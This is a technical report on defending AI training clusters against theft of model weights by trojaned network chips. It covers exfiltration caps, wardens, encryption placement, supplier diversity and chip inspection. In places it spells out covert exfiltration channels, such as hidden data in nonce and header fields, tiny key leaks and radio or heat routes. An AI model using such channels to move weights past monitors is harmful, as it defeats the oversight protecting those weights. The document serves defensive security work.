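The SL5 draft builds on a control in the US government's security catalogue that calls for regular exfiltration tests. A defender could send a large file of random data over every link on the map, first one link at a time and then all at once, and measure how fast it arrives at the other end. The test should include links that are normally idle.

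Some routes don't use network links. Cankaya and colleagues list radio signals, power lines and heat as ways around their device. Greenblatt adds storage devices that staff carry out, and proposes a building with one entrance, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and searches of everyone who leaves. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices from areas that hold protected data. A network cap doesn't affect these routes, though using them generally takes a second device or a person near the cluster.

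### Whether the limiting device is independent

Switches and NICs can often limit how fast they send data. This can restrain misbehaving software, but a trojan in the same chip could ignore the limit while the chip still reported enforcing it. A suspect switch ASIC's rate limit is therefore no more trustworthy than that switch's own traffic log.

Greenblatt proposes using outgoing cables that physically can't carry data at a high rate. If the only way out is a 10 Mb/s link, a trojan further inside can't make it faster. Optical splitters on the outgoing fibre can also feed several separate counters, built with different manufacturing processes from the usual equipment. The counters can be very simple because they only add up traffic, and if each has its own display, it doesn't need a network connection.

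The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in series on each link between sites, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The same rule would make sense for rate limiters and wardens. The devices should also use different network chips, because two brands of equipment may contain the same switch ASIC.

Cankaya and colleagues favour FPGAs for the warden because a chip manufacturer can't know in advance which circuit the owner will load. This makes a useful factory trojan harder to design, but it doesn't protect the configuration file, which someone could alter during delivery. The owner would need to load and check that file after the device arrives.

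A defender can also check a warden from the outside, using passive taps on either side to record its input and output. Because the defender knows the random numbers and the schedule, they can predict the correct output, and any packet that differs is evidence of a fault or a trojan. This is much easier than checking a NIC, because there is no exact reference to compare a NIC's free header fields and timing against.

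### When training needs to send a lot of data

Caps work best when the cluster has little to send, but a cluster that trains across several sites has to send a lot. In the earlier two-site example, gradients average 56 Gb/s in each direction. A cap would have to be at least that high, and at that rate 1 TB can leave the cluster in 143 seconds.

Any link that can carry one full set of gradients a day can also carry a full copy of the model, which is about the same size, so sending gradients less often doesn't solve the problem. For the example model, one copy a day takes only 13 Mb/s. Reinforcement learning with inference servers at another site is worse, because the weights themselves have to leave the cluster after each update.

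A warden could protect such a link better than a cap could. Encryption devices at both ends, separate from the suspect NICs, could send a constant stream of equal-sized packets, each with a new outer header. Someone tapping the fibre could then not see the original headers or timing. A receiver inside the other site could still read them after decryption, but it would need its own way to get the data out, so both sites would need equally strict controls on their other links.

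The constant stream would use a lot of bandwidth because training sends data in bursts. If the sites must finish each exchange in two seconds, the link must carry 560 Gb/s. To hide the bursts, it would have to run at that rate all the time, and 90% of the traffic would be dummy data.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter. Each Weight Enclave must fit inside one facility, and two enclaves can't have a direct network connection. If a transfer is too large for the cap, staff must carry it on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this could make training across sites infeasible. It offers one speculative example, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

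The 140 GB would fit easily on one drive, but the training method would have to change a lot. At one step every 20 seconds, each site would take 4,320 steps between exchanges instead of the current one. A trojan could still hide data on the drive, but that data would only reach another enclave with its own cap.

The draft leaves open whether a long-distance link can be secure enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If it can, the ban on direct connections may be stricter than necessary. If not, a developer that wants this level of protection has to fit each training run into one facility or find a training method that works with very rare exchanges between facilities.

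## Reduce what a single chip can read or hide

Caps and wardens limit what leaves a cluster, but a trojaned chip inside the cluster can still read whatever passes through it. Encryption prevents this only if a different chip encrypts the data before it reaches the trojaned chip and keeps the key. Buying from several suppliers and inspecting chips before installation can also reduce the chance that one altered design defeats every defence.

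### Where to encrypt

Encryption protects data from the chips between the device that encrypts it and the device that decrypts it. For a block of weights on its way from one GPU to another, the choices are:

| Place of encryption | Chips that handle readable weights | Chips that handle only ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Each link separately (MACsec) | Both NICs, every switch | None |
| First and last switch | Both NICs, both of those switches | Switches in between |
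| NIC or DPU (IPsec, PSP, Ultra Ethernet) | Both NICs or DPUs | Switches |
| Separate encryptor beside each NIC | Both NICs, both encryptors | Switches |
| Server's CPU | GPUs, CPUs | NICs, DPUs, switches |
| GPU | GPUs | All the others |

MACsec is the standard way to encrypt an Ethernet link. Each switch decrypts the packet, reads its address and encrypts it again for the next link. MACsec stops someone who taps the fibre from reading the traffic, but it doesn't stop a trojan in any of the chips. It adds up to 32 bytes per packet, about 0.8% for full-size training packets.

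Encryption in the switches does little better, because it would give the readable data and the keys to a switch ASIC, one of the chips that might contain a trojan. It is also slow. Bångsbo and colleagues chose a programmable switch, Intel's Tofino, because one device could then protect servers with any make of NIC. The switch has no encryption hardware, so a packet has to loop through it ten times for every 16 bytes of contents, or 2,560 times for a 4,096-byte training packet. Even with only 256 bytes per packet, the prototype lost 18% of packets at 0.03 Gb/s. It used ECB, the simplest mode of the AES cipher, which leaves patterns visible because it turns identical blocks of data into identical ciphertext. Intel began phasing out Tofino in 2025.

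IPsec, PSP and the security layer of Ultra Ethernet can all encrypt traffic from one NIC to another. IPsec is the long-established standard for IP traffic. Google designed PSP for networks with very many connections, so the receiving NIC derives each connection's key from a master key instead of storing every key. Ultra Ethernet, a 2025 industry specification for AI networks, lets a group of machines share key material for a similar reason. Both designs save memory but increase the damage one bad NIC could do. A NIC's PSP master key is enough to decrypt all the protected traffic sent to that NIC, and a shared group key could be enough to decrypt traffic between other machines.

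MRC clusters would need extra work to use any of them. Sohan and colleagues list no encryption layer among the MRC headers, and they say clean-slate designs such as Ultra Ethernet require new hardware and software. Packet trimming is another obstacle, because IPsec and PSP put an authentication tag at the end of each packet, and a congested switch that trims the packet would cut the tag off. The receiving NIC needs the trimmed packet to request a retransmission, but could not verify it without the tag.

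NICs with built-in encryption are on sale. NVIDIA advertises IPsec and MACsec on its ConnectX-7 cards, and Broadcom advertises PSP at full link speed on the Thor Ultra, the card in one of the MRC testbeds. Bångsbo and colleagues warn that such cards tie the buyer to one vendor. The open NIC design *RoCE BALBOA* shows that encryption doesn't have to slow a 100 Gb/s link. Its AES unit sits directly in a data path that handles 64 bytes per clock cycle at 250 MHz, or 128 Gb/s.

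These cards protect the cable and the switches, but not against a trojan in the card itself, which also holds the keys.

### Encryption in the GPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is the closest commercial product to encryption in the GPU. It combines the GPU with a protected virtual machine on the CPU to form a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory and processing that the machine's operator can't read. It encrypts data on NVLink and on the PCIe bus. The PCIe encryption matters here because the ConnectX-8 NIC contains a PCIe switch. In a server that connects its GPUs through that switch, the NIC chip may carry traffic between GPU and CPU that never enters the network.

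Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, using a server with eight B200 GPUs. Training slowed by 10–13% with 16-bit values and by 24% with 8-bit values. They attribute the training slowdown entirely to encrypted exchanges between GPUs, since the calculations ran at full speed. The slowdown was probably larger with 8-bit values because the GPUs finished their calculations sooner, so communication took up more of the total time. Well-configured inference slowed by only 1–3%.

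Another study found much higher costs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, trained several models on four GPUs. On average, a training step took 8.68 times as long with encryption, and for the language model GPT-2-XL it took 41.6 times as long. The main cause was the number of separate messages. In a ring all-reduce of S bytes over N GPUs, each GPU has to protect 2(N−1) outgoing messages, which costs roughly

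2(N−1) × a + 2(N−1)/N × S × b

where a is the fixed cost per message and b the cost per byte. The second term hardly changes as the cluster grows, but the first grows with every added GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured a fixed cost of 3–6 microseconds for small encrypted PCIe transfers. At 5 microseconds, a ring of 64 GPUs would lose 0.63 milliseconds per all-reduce. A training step with 1,000 small all-reduces would lose 0.63 seconds, while one with ten large ones would lose 6 milliseconds. Bundling more gradients into each exchange did help a lot in the experiment, but GPT-2-XL still took 3.03 times as long as without encryption. The two studies used different models and training software, so newer hardware may explain only part of the difference between them.

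### The gap between servers

Both sets of results are for GPUs that exchange data over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid explicitly leave out RDMA between servers, which is the traffic a NIC carries.

In the arrangement that Lee and colleagues describe, the protected virtual machine on the CPU handles networking. The GPU encrypts its data and sends it to the CPU, which decrypts it, encrypts it again for the network and gives the ciphertext to the NIC. This keeps readable weights away from the NIC, but it is slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s between CPU and GPU, because only about one CPU core at a time can do the encryption for each GPU. Using 16 threads instead of one cut the transfer speed from the CPU to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s.

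In the fully sharded example, each GPU receives 15.3 GB of weights from other servers in every all-gather. That takes about 0.15 seconds at the full speed of an 800 Gb/s NIC and at least 1.5 seconds through the CPU.

One way to avoid the detour is to bring the NIC into the trusted area. TDISP, a PCIe standard, lets a protected virtual machine check a device's identity and firmware before giving it direct access to protected memory. This suits a cloud customer who distrusts the cloud provider but trusts the chip maker. But it removes the protection against a hardware trojan, because the NIC can read the weights again. A buyer who sees "confidential RDMA" in a product description should therefore ask which chip holds the keys.

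The other way is for the GPU to encrypt each block itself and put the ciphertext in a buffer the NIC can read. NCCL often copies data into a transport buffer before sending it, so the GPU could encrypt the data during that copy. Systems that skip the copy to save time would have to restore it. The NIC would need access only to the buffer, not to the rest of GPU memory. Neither study measured such a design.

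The SL5 draft requires something close to it, with data that arrives encrypted and becomes readable only inside the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on the CPU's protected environment, for example, and vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. The SL5 draft advises buyers to negotiate these features while a chip is being designed, since nobody can add them afterwards.

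GPU encryption also rules out in-network reduction, as encryption between NICs does. Asad and Grunseid encountered a similar restriction inside a single server, where confidential mode blocks NVSwitch multicast, so some all-reduce software has to use another method.

To prevent leaks, the mode also stops NVIDIA's profiler from tracing GPU activity and makes the GPU's fine-grained timers unreliable. A defender who plans to compare network traffic with SigmaTrace logs should first test whether SigmaTrace's tracing still works in this mode.

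### What a chip can do with ciphertext

A trojaned NIC that receives only ciphertext can still add packets, alter headers and shift timing, but the data it can send this way is less valuable. It has only the ciphertext and the traffic pattern, meaning the size and time of each transfer and the machines involved. The pattern could reveal how the operator has divided the model, and perhaps the model's approximate size, but not the weights.

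A thief who has recorded the ciphertext can read it by also stealing the keys, which are tiny. Suppose each of the 64 GPUs in the example protects its share of the weights with its own 256-bit key. All 64 keys together take up 2 kB, so leaking that much more would expose the whole 140 GB model, and bandwidth caps can't stop a leak that small.

The keys should therefore stay in memory that the NIC can't reach, inside the GPU or in the CPU's protected memory. Changing the keys often limits how much recorded traffic each key unlocks. This protects weights less than most data, because fully sharded training resends the weights in every batch and one captured pass is enough to recover them.

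Encryption can also create new places to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues point out that an operator who can freely choose encryption keys could signal through that choice, and a chip that chooses keys could do the same. PSP packets also carry an 8-byte value that must never repeat under the same key. If the NIC could choose this value freely, it could hide up to 195 MB/s of data there at full speed, twice the limit for MRC's entropy value. Requiring the value to be a simple counter fixes this, because a checker can predict it.

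GPU encryption makes some tests easier. If the GPUs add an authentication tag to each message, the receiving GPU will reject any contents that a NIC or switch has changed, so a trojan can't hide data there without causing errors. The tag doesn't cover the headers, which the NIC adds later, but they stay readable, so a passive tap can check them. MACsec, in contrast, hides nearly the whole packet from the defender's tap unless the defender has the link's keys.

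### Buying from different suppliers

A second supplier helps most when its device checks or restricts the first supplier's chip. For example, a switch or tap from one company can count the packets that another company's NIC sends. A thief would then have to compromise both devices to hide the extra packets.

Two encryptors in series work in a similar way. The one nearer the cluster reads the original data, but the second re-encrypts everything the first sends. The second reads only the first one's ciphertext. A trojan in either device alone doesn't give an outsider readable contents, although the outer device still controls the timing and headers of what leaves.

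What two suppliers share can matter more than how trustworthy each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two has a 1% chance of being compromised. If they are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%. If there is also a 0.1% chance that something they share is compromised, and that would compromise both, the chance rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

The SL5 draft defines different suppliers as different companies, which is too loose for this threat. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware trojans mainly in early design and manufacturing, and rival companies often use the same firms at those stages.

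| What two suppliers may share | How the check fails | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks, such as PCIe controllers or processor cores | One altered block ends up in both chips | Ask for a list of licensed blocks and their origin |
| Factory or packaging company | The same insider can alter both chips | Ask where each chip was made and packaged |
| Network chip inside two brands of equipment | The checker has the same trojan as the suspect | Compare chip models instead of brands |
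| Optical modules, which contain their own signal-processing chips | A tap can't separate the module's changes from the NIC's | Swap in another maker's module and repeat the test |

Suppliers may not agree to disclose all this. But the draft calls for an inventory of direct suppliers and for checks on companies further up the chain, so a large buyer could make disclosure a condition of the contract.

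Simple parts avoid much of the problem. Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters so that neither side has to trust the other's processors, and they list FPGA network cards and taps already on sale that handle 10–400 Gb/s. Even the fastest of these are too slow for an 800 Gb/s link, but they can handle one 100 or 200 Gb/s MRC plane. *RoCE BALBOA* could be a starting point for such a device because its owner can read the design before loading it, although it implements RoCEv2, not MRC.

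Mixing NICs from two makers within a cluster may not limit what a trojan can read. In the fully sharded example, the eight NICs in any one server together handle the entire model. If half the servers have cards from maker A and half from maker B, a trojan in either design still exposes all the weights, and the buyer has two designs to worry about instead of one. MRC makes mixing easier because its specification is open and several companies build cards for it.

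Network cards from two makers would have to be mixed within each server. If every server had four cards from each maker, in the same positions, each design would handle only half the weights. Few buyers can order servers this way, because manufacturers often build the network cards in. A small group of servers with another maker's cards is still useful for comparison tests.

### What inspection can establish

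*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check chips from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique is sufficient. It recommends combining several and applying the strictest checks to the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. Cankaya and colleagues take three examples of attacks from the survey: inserting a trojan through a design block from another company, changing the chemical doping of existing transistors without moving any wires, and swapping the piece of silicon inside the package. An owner can't repair any of these with a software update.

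The most direct check is to photograph the circuits with an electron microscope and compare them with the design. All About Circuits describes one such method from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. To test it, one team made ten small changes to the design files for each of four chips, so that the chips no longer matched their files. A second team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, the most advanced of the four, and current network chips have much smaller features.

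Imaging also takes a long time. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from two minutes to almost 31 days, depending on the settings, for a chip 1.5 mm on each side made with old 130-nanometre technology. A network chip of 800 mm², close to the largest that factories can print in one piece, has about 356 times the area. At the slowest setting, one microscope would need about 30 years to image one layer of that chip. Faster settings reduce this to hours or days but show less detail.

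This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, assumes that any analysis is destructive. The odds work as they do for taps on randomly chosen links. If the trojan is in the design, a single chip is enough, provided the inspection recognises it. If someone altered 300 cards out of 100,000 during delivery, a sample of 20 has a 5.8% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires inspecting about 1,000. Inspecting a few samples therefore works much better against changes made at the factory than against tampering in transit.

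The buyer should choose the sample after delivery so that the supplier can't pick clean chips for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes that inspectors examine the design and then a few randomly selected finished chips. The design review is essential because a chip whose original design contains a trojan will still match the design. Network chip makers rarely show customers their designs, but Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral inspection bodies and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets.

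Methods that leave the chip intact show less detail. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes shining infrared light through the back of a chip and photographing it with a lightly modified digital camera. The pictures can rule out large blocks of extra circuitry, while the chip's self-tests check the smaller details. An inspector would have to remove a NIC's heat sink to get a clear view. Becker, one of the Bochum researchers, told COMPAMED that X-ray imaging with a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, had produced early successes. Becker added that tests of a chip's inputs and outputs could never be as accurate as imaging.

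| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware attestation | Changed firmware | Any change to the circuits |
| Functional tests on samples | Missing or broken security features | A trojan that is inactive during the test |
| X-ray of the package | Extra or swapped silicon | Small changes within the silicon |
| Infrared imaging with self-tests | Large blocks of added circuitry | Small changes that the self-tests also miss |
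| Electron microscope and design files | Added or replaced circuits | A trojan in the design, and possibly changed doping |

Attestation checks only a device's firmware, which is less than its name suggests. When the device starts, it calculates a hash of its firmware and signs the hash with a key stored in the chip. A remote computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. Like the signature check on BlueField cards, attestation cannot detect altered circuits, because a trojaned chip can run the right firmware and sign the right hash with its genuine key. It also covers only start-up, so it may miss an attack on the running device.

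Attestation is still worth using, because firmware is much easier to alter than a finished chip. Functional tests complement it. The SL5 draft calls for buyers to test a sample of AI accelerators to confirm that memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. A defender could test NICs in a similar way by trying to make a card read memory that software hasn't registered for it.

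### What to do first

For a new cluster, the order depends mainly on what would be hard to change later:

1. Route everything that leaves through a few narrow links. This limits the theft of weights even if every other measure fails, and it is difficult to add once other systems depend on fast connections.
2. Write encryption between servers into the GPU contract, with keys that the NIC can't read, and ask for a demonstration at full network speed. This is the only measure here that takes readable weights away from the NIC. If no supplier can provide it, choose a training layout that keeps the weights inside each server where the model fits.
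3. Fit optical splitters during cabling and buy the recorders from another supplier, after checking which chips and factories they share with the NICs. Fitting splitters later means interrupting live links.
4. Send a random sample of chips for inspection, starting with the models that handle weights and have a link out. This comes last because it is slow and its results are the least certain.

An existing cluster has to start with measures that don't require new GPUs:

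1. Find every exit and limit it. This needs no changes to the servers.
2. Turn on signed firmware and attestation, and restrict each NIC to the memory it needs. These steps are cheap and address firmware tampering, which is more likely than a trojan in the silicon.
3. Encrypt links between buildings with devices separate from the NICs. These links are the easiest for an outsider to tap, and there are few of them.
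4. Put taps on the NICs at the top of the exposure map, since covering every link would cost far more.
5. Keep failed cards for destructive inspection. They cost nothing extra, and although they aren't a random sample, a trojan in the chip's design would be in them too.
6. Try GPU encryption between servers on a small job. With the route through the CPU limited to about a tenth of the NIC's speed, most operators will probably have to wait for their next generation of hardware.
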